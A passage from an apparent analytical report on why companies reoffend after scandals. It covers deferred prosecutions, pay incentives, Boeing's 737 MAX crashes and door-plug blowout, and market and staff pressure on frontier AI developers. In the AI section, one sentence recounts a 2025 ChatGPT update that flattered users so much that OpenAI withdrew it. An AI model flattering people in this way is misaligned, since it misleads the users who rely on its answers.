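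Convicted companies did not have fewer later prosecutions than companies given deferred prosecutions, although critics of deferred prosecutions expect the stigma of conviction to deter more. The reforms and supervision that usually come with a deferred prosecution may explain its apparent advantage. Shirley cites research by Gallo and colleagues in which companies with an outside monitor committed fewer regulatory violations during their probation and more after it ended. The monitors seem to have restrained the companies without changing them permanently.

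Shirley presents these results as associations because prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over the other. The two groups had also committed different offences. Prosecutors settled 84% of financial crimes without a conviction, while guilty pleas were more common for environmental crimes. Deferred prosecutions became more common over the period, so many of these companies had less time for new crimes to be discovered before the data end in 2018. This could make their later record look better than it was.

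### Misconduct that still pays

A company has a reason to offend again if the first offence was profitable even after the penalty. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites Atkinson's estimate that companies profit from the largest violations of the Clean Air Act even after paying the fines. It then shows how a company can use managers' pay to weaken the effect of a fine.

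In their model, a manager receives a small share of profits and divides the company's resources between a useful activity and a harmful one. In their numerical example, the manager puts 36% of resources into the harmful activity, which does 9 units of harm. The government then introduces a fine that rises with the amount of harmful activity. If the manager's pay stays the same, the model's formulas give a fall in the harmful activity to 27% and in the harm to 7.8 units. (The paper's own table has 26% and 7.65.)

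But the manager is now leaving some of the company's resources idle, because the fine has reduced the reward for using them. Shareholders respond by raising the manager's share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%. The manager then uses the idle resources in both activities again, and the harm rises to about 8.2 units, so the change in pay undoes nearly a third of the fine's benefit.

A company can also protect managers from personal fines by insuring them or giving them more shares. Admati and colleagues model only fines, but lost customers reduce profits too, so managers' pay could weaken a reputational sanction in a similar way. A board can cause this without wanting misconduct if it rewards managers for profit without asking where the profit came from.

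A stricter limit on a harmful activity can lead a company to do more of it. Suppose the company in the example pays a fixed fine of 0.25 for exceeding the limit. It obeys a limit of 20% of resources because exceeding it would bring in less than the fine. If the government lowers the limit to 5%, obeying would cost the company more than the fine, so it pays the fine and returns to 36%. A larger fine would solve the problem if prosecutors could impose it.

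### Whether a second scandal costs less

In the study of 535 crime announcements, share prices did not move significantly on average, but they fell significantly at companies that had faced earlier accusations. This counts against another possible explanation for repeat offending, that people react less to a second scandal because they already think badly of the company. Coombs's crisis theory also predicts that a similar past crisis increases the blame for a new one. A second scandal is harder to explain as bad luck and suggests that something is wrong with how the company operates.

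A smaller fall in the share price would not prove that investors had become more forgiving, because they may have partly expected the offence. Suppose another offence would cost a company $100 million and investors think there is a 40% chance of one. The company's market value is already $40 million lower, so it falls by only another $60 million when the news comes out. Shareholders are still $100 million worse off than if investors had been sure the company would not offend again.

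### Forgetting the lesson

Some companies may improve after a disaster and then slip back. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that companies focus more on safety after serious errors, and less on aims such as efficiency and innovation, but later shift back. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* reports that their study covered 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, companies ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results. Then the press lost interest, managers felt secure because there were no new errors, and launching products or cutting costs seemed more urgent.

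Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover and leadership changes among the reasons organizations forget. A company that replaces its managers after a scandal may therefore lose people who remember what went wrong, along with those responsible. The loss may be worth accepting, since Kluin and colleagues cite research in which offending fell after top management changed.

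This is only indirect evidence about repeat offending, because a drug error isn't necessarily misconduct and more extensive trials don't guarantee fewer errors. *Driven to Distraction* describes research on whether organisations learn from failure as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory.

The timing of repeat offences could help show whether companies reoffend because they forget or because misconduct is profitable. A company that forgets should comply for some years first, while one that profits from misconduct should resume as soon as it expects to get away with it. The rise in violations after monitors leave fits both explanations, because the company loses a reminder and is less likely to get caught. Boeing's repeated failures could also fit either explanation.

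### Shaming that lets an offender back in

The way people condemn a company may affect its later conduct too. In a 1989 book, the criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming. Reintegrative shaming condemns the offence but treats the offender as a worthwhile member of the community who can regain its respect, while stigmatising shaming condemns the offender as a whole. Braithwaite argued that stigma makes another offence more likely, because outcasts have less reason to care what the community thinks and may turn to others who approve of what they did.

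Managers can react this way too. If critics call everyone in an industry a criminal, its managers may decide that nothing they do will satisfy those critics. Kluin and colleagues note that companies may also break rules out of defiance when managers consider a regulator overzealous or unfair.

The best-known test on organisations is a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes by Toni Makkai and Braithwaite. Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors expressed disapproval but treated managers with respect, and worsened at homes whose inspectors stigmatised managers. This supports the theory, but inspectors may have been harsher at homes they could already see were getting worse. Inspectors also met the managers in person, which newspaper readers and investors almost never do, so the result may not apply to a national scandal.

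PG&E had to buy advertisements publicizing its crimes. Under Braithwaite's theory, the company would also need a way to regain its standing, such as public conditions and an announcement once it had met them. The Federal Reserve gave Wells Fargo such a way when it imposed the asset cap.

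## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 door-plug blowout

Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people, according to Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*. Boeing then faced nearly every kind of pressure that companies face after a scandal, and it replaced its chief executive and reorganised its safety work. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a three-month-old 737 MAX over Oregon because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts.

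A design flaw led to the crashes and an assembly mistake led to the blowout, so fixing the first problem might not have prevented the second, as with PG&E's pipelines and power lines. But Boeing had promised reforms across the whole company, and the investigation of the blowout shows how far it had carried them out on the factory floor.

### How each audience reacted to the crashes

The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights that crashed, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about the software.

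Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019, four months after the first crash, then fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second. Some of that fall reflected the expected costs of compensation and of grounding the fleet.

Airlines had mixed reactions. The owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX aircraft in June 2019, while regulators still had the model grounded. Buyers cancelled hundreds of orders in 2020, but the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel by then, so the cancellations are poor evidence of distrust. Passengers had little influence because they usually choose a flight by its route, time and price, although the travel site Kayak let users filter out the MAX.

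Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, but the departures from the production line probably mattered most for safety. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the blowout, describes them. Before 2018, Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. After the crashes it cut production and stopped replacing people who left, and in the pandemic many of its most experienced workers retired. When it began hiring quickly in 2022, many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The manager of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from nearly 50% to between 25% and 30%.

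The penalty for the crashes may therefore have made a later failure more likely. The pandemic caused much of the damage, and the NTSB points out that inexperienced workers can still meet safety standards with good training and supervision. But Boeing never assessed the risk of rebuilding its workforce so quickly.

### What Boeing promised

Boeing's main safety reform predated the crashes. In 2015, to settle 13 FAA investigations into quality and certification lapses, the company agreed to create a safety management system, a company-wide method of finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. In 2009, it had told the FAA that it expected such a system to have small benefits.

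After the crashes, Boeing put all its engineers under the chief engineer, created a product safety organisation, and made the reforms in the table. Congress had ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. Most of the findings come from the panel's February 2024 report, FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The finding about the 737 line comes from the NTSB.

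| Reform | What reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Board committee on safety (2019) | It advised on executives' pay, but product safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus |
| Speak Up, an online channel for reporting concerns (2019) | Staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| Separate management for employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf (2021) | Interference became harder, but retaliation through pay or furlough rankings was still possible |
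| Safety management system (in operation from 2021) | Boeing had not fully extended it to the 737 production line by January 2024 |

The separate management matters because the FAA delegates much of its checking to Boeing. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests or inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf, and a manager who controls their pay could push them to approve something unsafe. Some of these engineers told the panel that they rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

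### How the aircraft left without its bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit the airline doesn't need. Four bolts stop it from sliding upward and coming free. The NTSB used work records, text messages and interviews to reconstruct what happened to the bolts.

On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff in Renton, Washington, recorded five damaged rivets beside the left door plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. A Spirit contractor signed a record saying the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit later said that the mechanic had mistaken the aircraft for another. The argument lasted until mid-September, while the aircraft kept moving down the production line.

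To replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug and take out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required a final inspection. A work log entry on 17 September noted that any removal would need this record. Someone opened the plug the next morning without creating it. The worker who normally did this job was on leave, and none of the four other door workers the NTSB interviewed had ever opened a plug.

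Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door workers were on duty. A photograph from 6:39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day, an inspector signed off the rivet job after checking the paperwork, not the aircraft. The paperwork included no record that anyone had opened the plug, and the wall panels now hid the empty bolt holes.

*NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (Washington Examiner) reports that the door plug crept upward over 154 flights. It came off about six minutes after take-off from Portland, at roughly 14,800 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one of the four missing bolts could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never found out who had closed the plug.

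Missing bolts seem to have been rare. The FAA ordered inspections of 171 similar aircraft, and every plug inspected had its bolts. Boeing also had records of 62 earlier times when workers had opened or removed a plug, all with the correct paperwork. Those records are weaker evidence because they would omit any undocumented opening.

### Ten years of warnings about one procedure

The wider problem of undocumented removals was well known. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA from 2018 to 2023, and Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about it from 2020. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024.

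So warnings did come through Speak Up, despite the distrust. Boeing opened a formal risk review of part removals in June 2023, three months before the bolts were removed from this aircraft, so the warnings had also reached senior managers. The review was still going on when the plug blew out.

The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's remedies. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, but none of the findings cited the removal instruction. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. The NTSB's summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, gives Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the blowout and the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause.

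### What managers described and what staff knew

The expert panel had done most of its work before the blowout. Its members interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, analysed seven staff surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Managers described a "safety journey" that began after the crashes, while many employees couldn't explain the safety programmes or doubted they would last.

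The NTSB's interviews at Renton were consistent with this. Boeing had required all employees to take training on the safety management system in 2021, 2022 and 2023, yet none of 15 people from the production line, some of them Spirit contractors, could say what the system was. Boeing measured the training by how many people completed it, and the FAA panel found no measure of whether they had learned anything.

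The two investigations' findings differ slightly on whether employees feared speaking up. Some employees who do checks for the FAA told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from their own chain of command. At Renton, most of the workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to a manager, though a few feared reprisals. None of the workers interviewed said that anyone had pressured them to do work beyond their abilities.

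Neither set of interviews can show how common retaliation was. The panel gave examples but no count, and even a count of complaints would be ambiguous, because complaints can rise when employees start to trust the reporting system. The NTSB had planned to survey Boeing's workforce in October 2024, which would have helped. A seven-week strike disrupted that plan, and the board decided that answers collected afterwards would no longer describe the factory as it had been in 2023. It asked the FAA to set up an independent review of safety culture instead.

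### Which reforms had substance

What happened at Renton suggests that the safety management system was close to decoupling. Boeing had the manuals, the training and the FAA's approval, but workers on the line didn't know what the system was for. Boeing had been aiming to bring it fully into production by 2025, so slow implementation is a fairer description than pretence. Still, eight years had already passed since Boeing promised the system to settle enforcement cases, and Short and Toffel found promises less reliable when made under that kind of pressure.

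Putting the employees who check work for the FAA under separate management was a more substantial change, because it reduced their former managers' power over them. But when the panel asked for figures on whether such measures had worked, Boeing provided none.

One of several changes to the work since the blowout is a rule Boeing calls "move ready", which prevents a 737 from advancing to the next position on the line until workers have finished certain jobs. If the rule had applied in September 2023, the dispute over the rivets might have stopped the aircraft. Managers can still move an unfinished aircraft if they assess the risk and have a plan to deal with it, so the rule's value depends on how often they use this exception.

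New members of the door team must now perform each task ten times under supervision, and Boeing keeps a record of it. Previously, new workers learned from experienced colleagues, with no list of tasks to master. Boeing and Spirit have also redesigned the plug so that workers can't install the wall panel unless a backup device is holding the plug in place, and removed bolts hang visibly from cords. The redesign is the most convincing change because it works even if workers forget the paperwork. In May 2025 the design still needed certification, and Boeing expected to put it into new aircraft in 2026.

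Other measures resemble ones that had already failed. Boeing had all its factory employees sign alerts about removals and rework, although its 12 earlier alerts hadn't solved the problem. More than 70,000 employees attended meetings about quality. Managers heard complaints about training there, but attendance figures can't show what managers did about them.

Boeing and the FAA also chose six indicators to track, including hours of rework per aircraft and the number of jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. These two are good measures of defects and out-of-sequence work, and a steady fall in both would be strong evidence of improvement. The NTSB describes the indicators but doesn't give their values, so its account doesn't show whether either of these has fallen. In June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive since August 2024,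 had made many safety improvements but that more was needed (OPB, 2025).

### Reputation, regulators and prosecutors

Reputational pressure on Boeing is easiest to see in its leadership changes. In March 2024, the heads of several US airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without the chief executive, Dave Calhoun. Days later, Calhoun announced plans to leave. Boeing also suffered a reputational loss in the strict sense when Alaska Airlines, which kept buying its aircraft, sent more inspectors to the factory and checked new planes more thoroughly on delivery.

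The FAA had more influence over the production line. It grounded the affected aircraft, put more inspectors in the factories and stopped Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 a month. It also required a detailed quality-improvement plan, and its senior officials met Boeing weekly to review progress. Boeing had known about the removal problem for a decade, but it introduced documented on-the-job training and the six indicators only after the blowout, when the FAA was checking its work. As at Wells Fargo, though, public anger may have made the regulator stricter.

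The production limit of 38 aircraft a month had little effect on Boeing at first, since it was building fewer than that for much of 2024. Once Boeing could build more, the limit gave it a reason to satisfy the FAA, much as the asset cap did for Wells Fargo with its regulator. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. By comparison, the $3.1 million in fines the agency had proposed a month earlier was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft.

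The criminal case had less visible effect on safety. In January 2021, Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement over its deception of the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The door plug blew out two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by not setting up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December.

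Under the Trump administration, the Justice Department chose not to prosecute Boeing in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and spending on compliance and safety. In November 2025, the judge disagreed with that decision but dismissed the charge at the department's request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing avoided a conviction even though, in the department's view, it had broken its deferred prosecution agreement. Other large companies could conclude that the threat behind such agreements is weak.

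Shareholders have had little success in court either. A Delaware judge dismissed a suit seeking to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety could not sue as a class, as Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports. Victims have done better, with a jury awarding $29 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

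### Why most airlines stayed

We may learn little about reputational sanctions in general from Boeing, because its customers had almost no other supplier. Airbus is the only other company that makes large numbers of comparable jets, and its waiting list is many years long. Switching is also expensive for an airline whose pilots and mechanics know only the 737. Southwest, which flies only 737s, has placed 84% of the orders for the Max 7, the smallest MAX (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*). It has kept waiting for the aircraft, which first flew in 2018.

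A long order book also delays the cost of losing customers. In June 2026, Boeing had 4,870 unfilled orders and was building between 42 and 47 MAX aircraft a month, according to *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026). At 47 a month, the orders would take 8.6 years to fill. If airlines cancelled 500 of them, Boeing could deliver the rest sooner and maintain the same production rate until the final year. At an interest rate of 8%, losing a dollar nine years from now is equivalent to losing 50 cents today. A production limit, by contrast, delays income immediately, because airlines pay most of the price on delivery.

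The explanation that airlines couldn't switch from Boeing fits the evidence well, so its second failure doesn't prove that reputational sanctions fail where customers can leave. But the explanation is only partial, because airlines that couldn't switch had more reason to demand improvements, and they seem to have helped remove a chief executive. The warnings about removal records also concerned a routine procedure that managers were already trying to fix. More competition would have given the managers a stronger reason to hurry, but they would still have had to work out how to write a clearer instruction.

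### Boeing in late 2026

Regulators are now letting Boeing expand. The FAA has certified the Max 7, and Johnsson and Ostrower report that Southwest could receive its first one as soon as 14 December. Canada expects to approve the largest version, the Max 10, within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Boeing has also started a new 737 assembly line, but it must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

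Production has been slow to settle at 47 a month. Ortberg attributes this to a lag in the supply of wings, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that Boeing aims to reach 52 a month in 2027. That would match its rate before the crashes.

That expansion will put the reforms under the same strain as the hiring rush of 2022. Managers will have to hold back unfinished aircraft while trying to meet a higher target, as memories of the blowout fade. The FAA will oversee the expansion while still correcting weaknesses that government auditors found in its oversight, work scheduled to run until March 2028. By May 2027, Boeing must also have a safety management system that meets federal rules, more than 11 years after it first agreed to create one.

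## What the research predicts for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, should be easier for customers to punish than Boeing was. Airlines that distrusted Boeing had almost no other supplier, but someone who distrusts OpenAI can switch from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini in a few minutes. So far, some customers have left, and developers have answered certain complaints within days. But most of these cases involved faulty products and a military contract, not the safety failures that critics fear most.

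### Harm to users and harm to everyone else

Markets have usually punished harm to third parties only weakly, so developers will probably respond faster to product faults than to warnings about catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gives bad advice harms its users, and other users can protect themselves by leaving, whereas a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would mostly harm people who had never paid for it.

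A catastrophe could harm customers along with the rest of the public, but cancelling a subscription wouldn't protect them, because the model is just as dangerous with one customer fewer. Anyone who cancels for this reason gives up the product for everyone's benefit, and Iacobucci expects most people to leave that sacrifice to others. If a catastrophe did happen, the developer could lose no more than the company was worth, however great the harm.

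Complaints about the product itself have led to quick changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts two cases from 2025. After an update made ChatGPT flatter people so much that many called it unusable, OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Later that year, users complained that a new model, GPT-5, lacked the manner of GPT-4o, which they had grown attached to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promptly brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

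The second case also shows that customers don't always push a developer towards safety. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. Users who wanted GPT-4o back were therefore asking for a model that OpenAI considered worse for some of them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, despite a campaign to keep it.

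The prediction would be wrong if a developer lost many customers over a danger to outsiders, such as careless security around a powerful model, while its product worked as well as ever.

### Customers who leave anyway

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses American credit and debit card records to track payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of these companies' services, and nearly all of them spent $30 a month or less. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later. Switching rose around major model releases.

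By comparison, companies that sell software to businesses keep a median of 91% of their revenue from existing customers each year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. If the same proportion of customers stays every year, the average customer pays for

1 ÷ (1 − retention rate) years

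A customer stays for an average of 1.25 years at 20% annual retention, 1.8 years at 45% and 11 years at 91%. At $20 a month, an AI subscriber would bring in a total of $300 to $436, while one who was as loyal as a business software customer would bring in nearly $2,700. A developer that drives a subscriber away therefore loses a few hundred dollars at most, before subtracting the cost of serving that person. It may also lose people who would have subscribed later.

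Klein and Leffler's model gives another reason to expect weak discipline, because it relies on sellers having future profits to protect. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having AI than about which company provides it, so competition should limit what companies can charge. Customers can punish a developer by switching, but the ease of switching also reduces the future profits it has to lose.

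Egan and colleagues allow for an exception. A developer whose model was much better than the others could charge more for it, and so would have larger profits at risk. But its customers would have less reason to leave over a scandal, just as airlines kept buying from Boeing.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card records can't show why anyone cancelled. The records also leave out free users and companies that pay through business contracts. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so the findings describe OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's.

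Business customers may have more influence than consumers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the leading models change often, but most firms mainly use a single model. Such firms may be slower to leave than consumers, but losing one may cost a developer much more.

If reputation matters more to consumers than these figures suggest, a developer that lost subscribers over a safety failure would not win them back with its next major release. Nobody has yet observed such a case, and the largest consumer protest so far was not about a safety failure.

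### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Activists started the QuitGPT campaign after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). The protest was therefore about military use and politics, and OpenAI had not broken a safety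 commitment.

The organisers' figures grew quickly, partly because they counted different things at different times.

| When | What the organisers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Pentagon deal | Pledges from people who had cancelled or said they would | 17,000 |
| Around 2 March | People who had cancelled, shared messages or signed up | 1.5 million |
| Early March | People who had taken any action | 2.5 million |
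| Later | People who had joined on social media or signed the petition | 4.5 million |
| Later | Cancellations the campaign had directly caused | 200,000 |

The second figure comes from Farrant (2026), *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The third comes from MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, which also reports that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. That looks like a misreading of the earlier total for all actions, because in a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put cancellations at only about 200,000. Their estimate is unverified.

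At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $13.1 billion in revenue that MediaPost gives for 2025. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, about 31 times that annual loss. Nobody could observe such a fall because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives independent estimates from an app-tracking company. On Saturday 28 February, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Over four days, the rate averaged three times that of the previous month. The organisers claim an increase of almost 600%, about twice the increase Lee reports for the peak day.

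A large percentage rise in uninstalls can still involve a small share of users. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend lull. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

Claude benefited. On 2 March, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time, though ChatGPT still had 60 times as many mobile users. Anthropic was well placed to gain because it had just refused terms that critics thought OpenAI had accepted.

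Advertising may explain part of the rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude was 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and had stayed in the top ten since. But Lee reports that it was more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, which would mean most of the final climb came during the dispute.

### After the boycott

OpenAI changed the contract within days. The original wording, which the company published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, the company announced new wording that barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

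The evidence that reputation mattered in this case is fairly strong. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to a widespread backlash, though the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording. Altman wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy." But customers, politicians and people in the industry all objected at once, so we can't tell whose criticism mattered most.

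Announcing a new clause is also easier than checking whether it is followed. Lawyers could argue over what counts as intentional surveillance, and the Pentagon will use the models on classified systems that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI says it can detect violations itself because it runs its own safety software and involves staff with security clearance. The campaign also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to technology companies' political funds, and said it would continue until someone had verified the changes.

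Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since many more people had the app by 2026. The boycott doesn't explain why OpenAI missed a target of one billion weekly users, because the deadline was the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

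ChatGPT had one billion monthly users by May, according to Sensor Tower (2026), so the boycott may have slowed its growth but didn't stop it. Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first three months of 2026 used ChatGPT only 5% less a month later.

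Paying customers moved more decisively. YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. But the boycott may explain little of this shift, because all of them were already paying for Claude before the Pentagon dispute and both companies changed their models in the meantime.

The company made a concession after heavy coverage, as happened in many of the boycotts King studied. This is some reason to expect a similar response to a well-publicised safety scandal. But the dispute had a famous opponent, a simple accusation and an obvious alternative product, and a complaint about how a company tests its models may have none of these.

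### Scarce staff

Employees should have more influence than customers, because few people can build frontier models and several rich companies want to hire them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the company reinstated Altman within days.

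The threat worked, but the employees used it to restore an executive whom the board had accused of withholding information. Far fewer people signed a safety letter the following June, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Staff pressure is therefore powerful when nearly everyone agrees, but employees may agree more readily on keeping a successful chief executive than on slowing down.

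Publicity has also helped employees who want to speak out. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. This reform is more convincing than most because former employees could check it in the letters the company sent them.

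Shares may discourage criticism even without such agreements. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. An employee who still holds the other 90% would lose money if a public warning lowered the price. Choi and Gipper describe stock options having a similar effect at companies with false accounts. But an employee who has sold enough shares to live on the proceeds can afford to resign.

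If shares mainly keep employees quiet, employees should issue more public warnings as restrictions on selling those shares end. If money from selling shares mainly makes leaving easier, resignations should rise, and the company could lose the people most likely to object. A rise in resignations over safety, followed by stricter testing, would be evidence that resignations can work as a sanction at these companies.

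### New shareholders

During the boycott, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so most outsiders had no shares to sell or vote. Anthropic's listing let ordinary investors buy some. It also raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company with that much new money has little need to please investors who refuse to fund it. Research on divestment also suggests that selling a large listed company's shares does little to change its behaviour, so shareholders who want safer conduct would probably do better to keep their shares and press for it.

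Anthropic's shares began trading the day after a coalition of prominent people called the company unsafe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares, sold at $83, closed at $97.17 while the Nasdaq index fell by 2.3%. This gain doesn't show that investors ignored the accusation, since new shares often rise on their first day because sellers price them cautiously. Without the accusation, the shares might have closed higher or at the same price. An event study can't estimate the difference because it needs earlier market prices, which a newly listed company doesn't have.

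Researchers will be able to measure the effect of Anthropic's next scandal much better. If a failure endangered only outsiders and Anthropic's shares still fell by several per cent more than expected costs could explain, researchers would again have to amend the usual finding that companies suffer little reputational loss for harming third parties.

### What companies promised the White House

Research on decoupling predicts that developers will keep the promises outsiders can check and neglect the rest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government obtained in 2023 and 2024, which ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to researching risks to society.

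Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its own models by trying to make them misbehave. A company earned a point for each question if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score on the three questions about this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

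This pattern fits the prediction, since a customer can't see how well a company guards its weights. But a low score doesn't prove the security was poor. Companies may keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish what they did. Some low-scoring companies also mainly used other developers' models and had fewer weights of their own to protect. The scores measure published evidence, so a company could raise its score just by describing what it already did.

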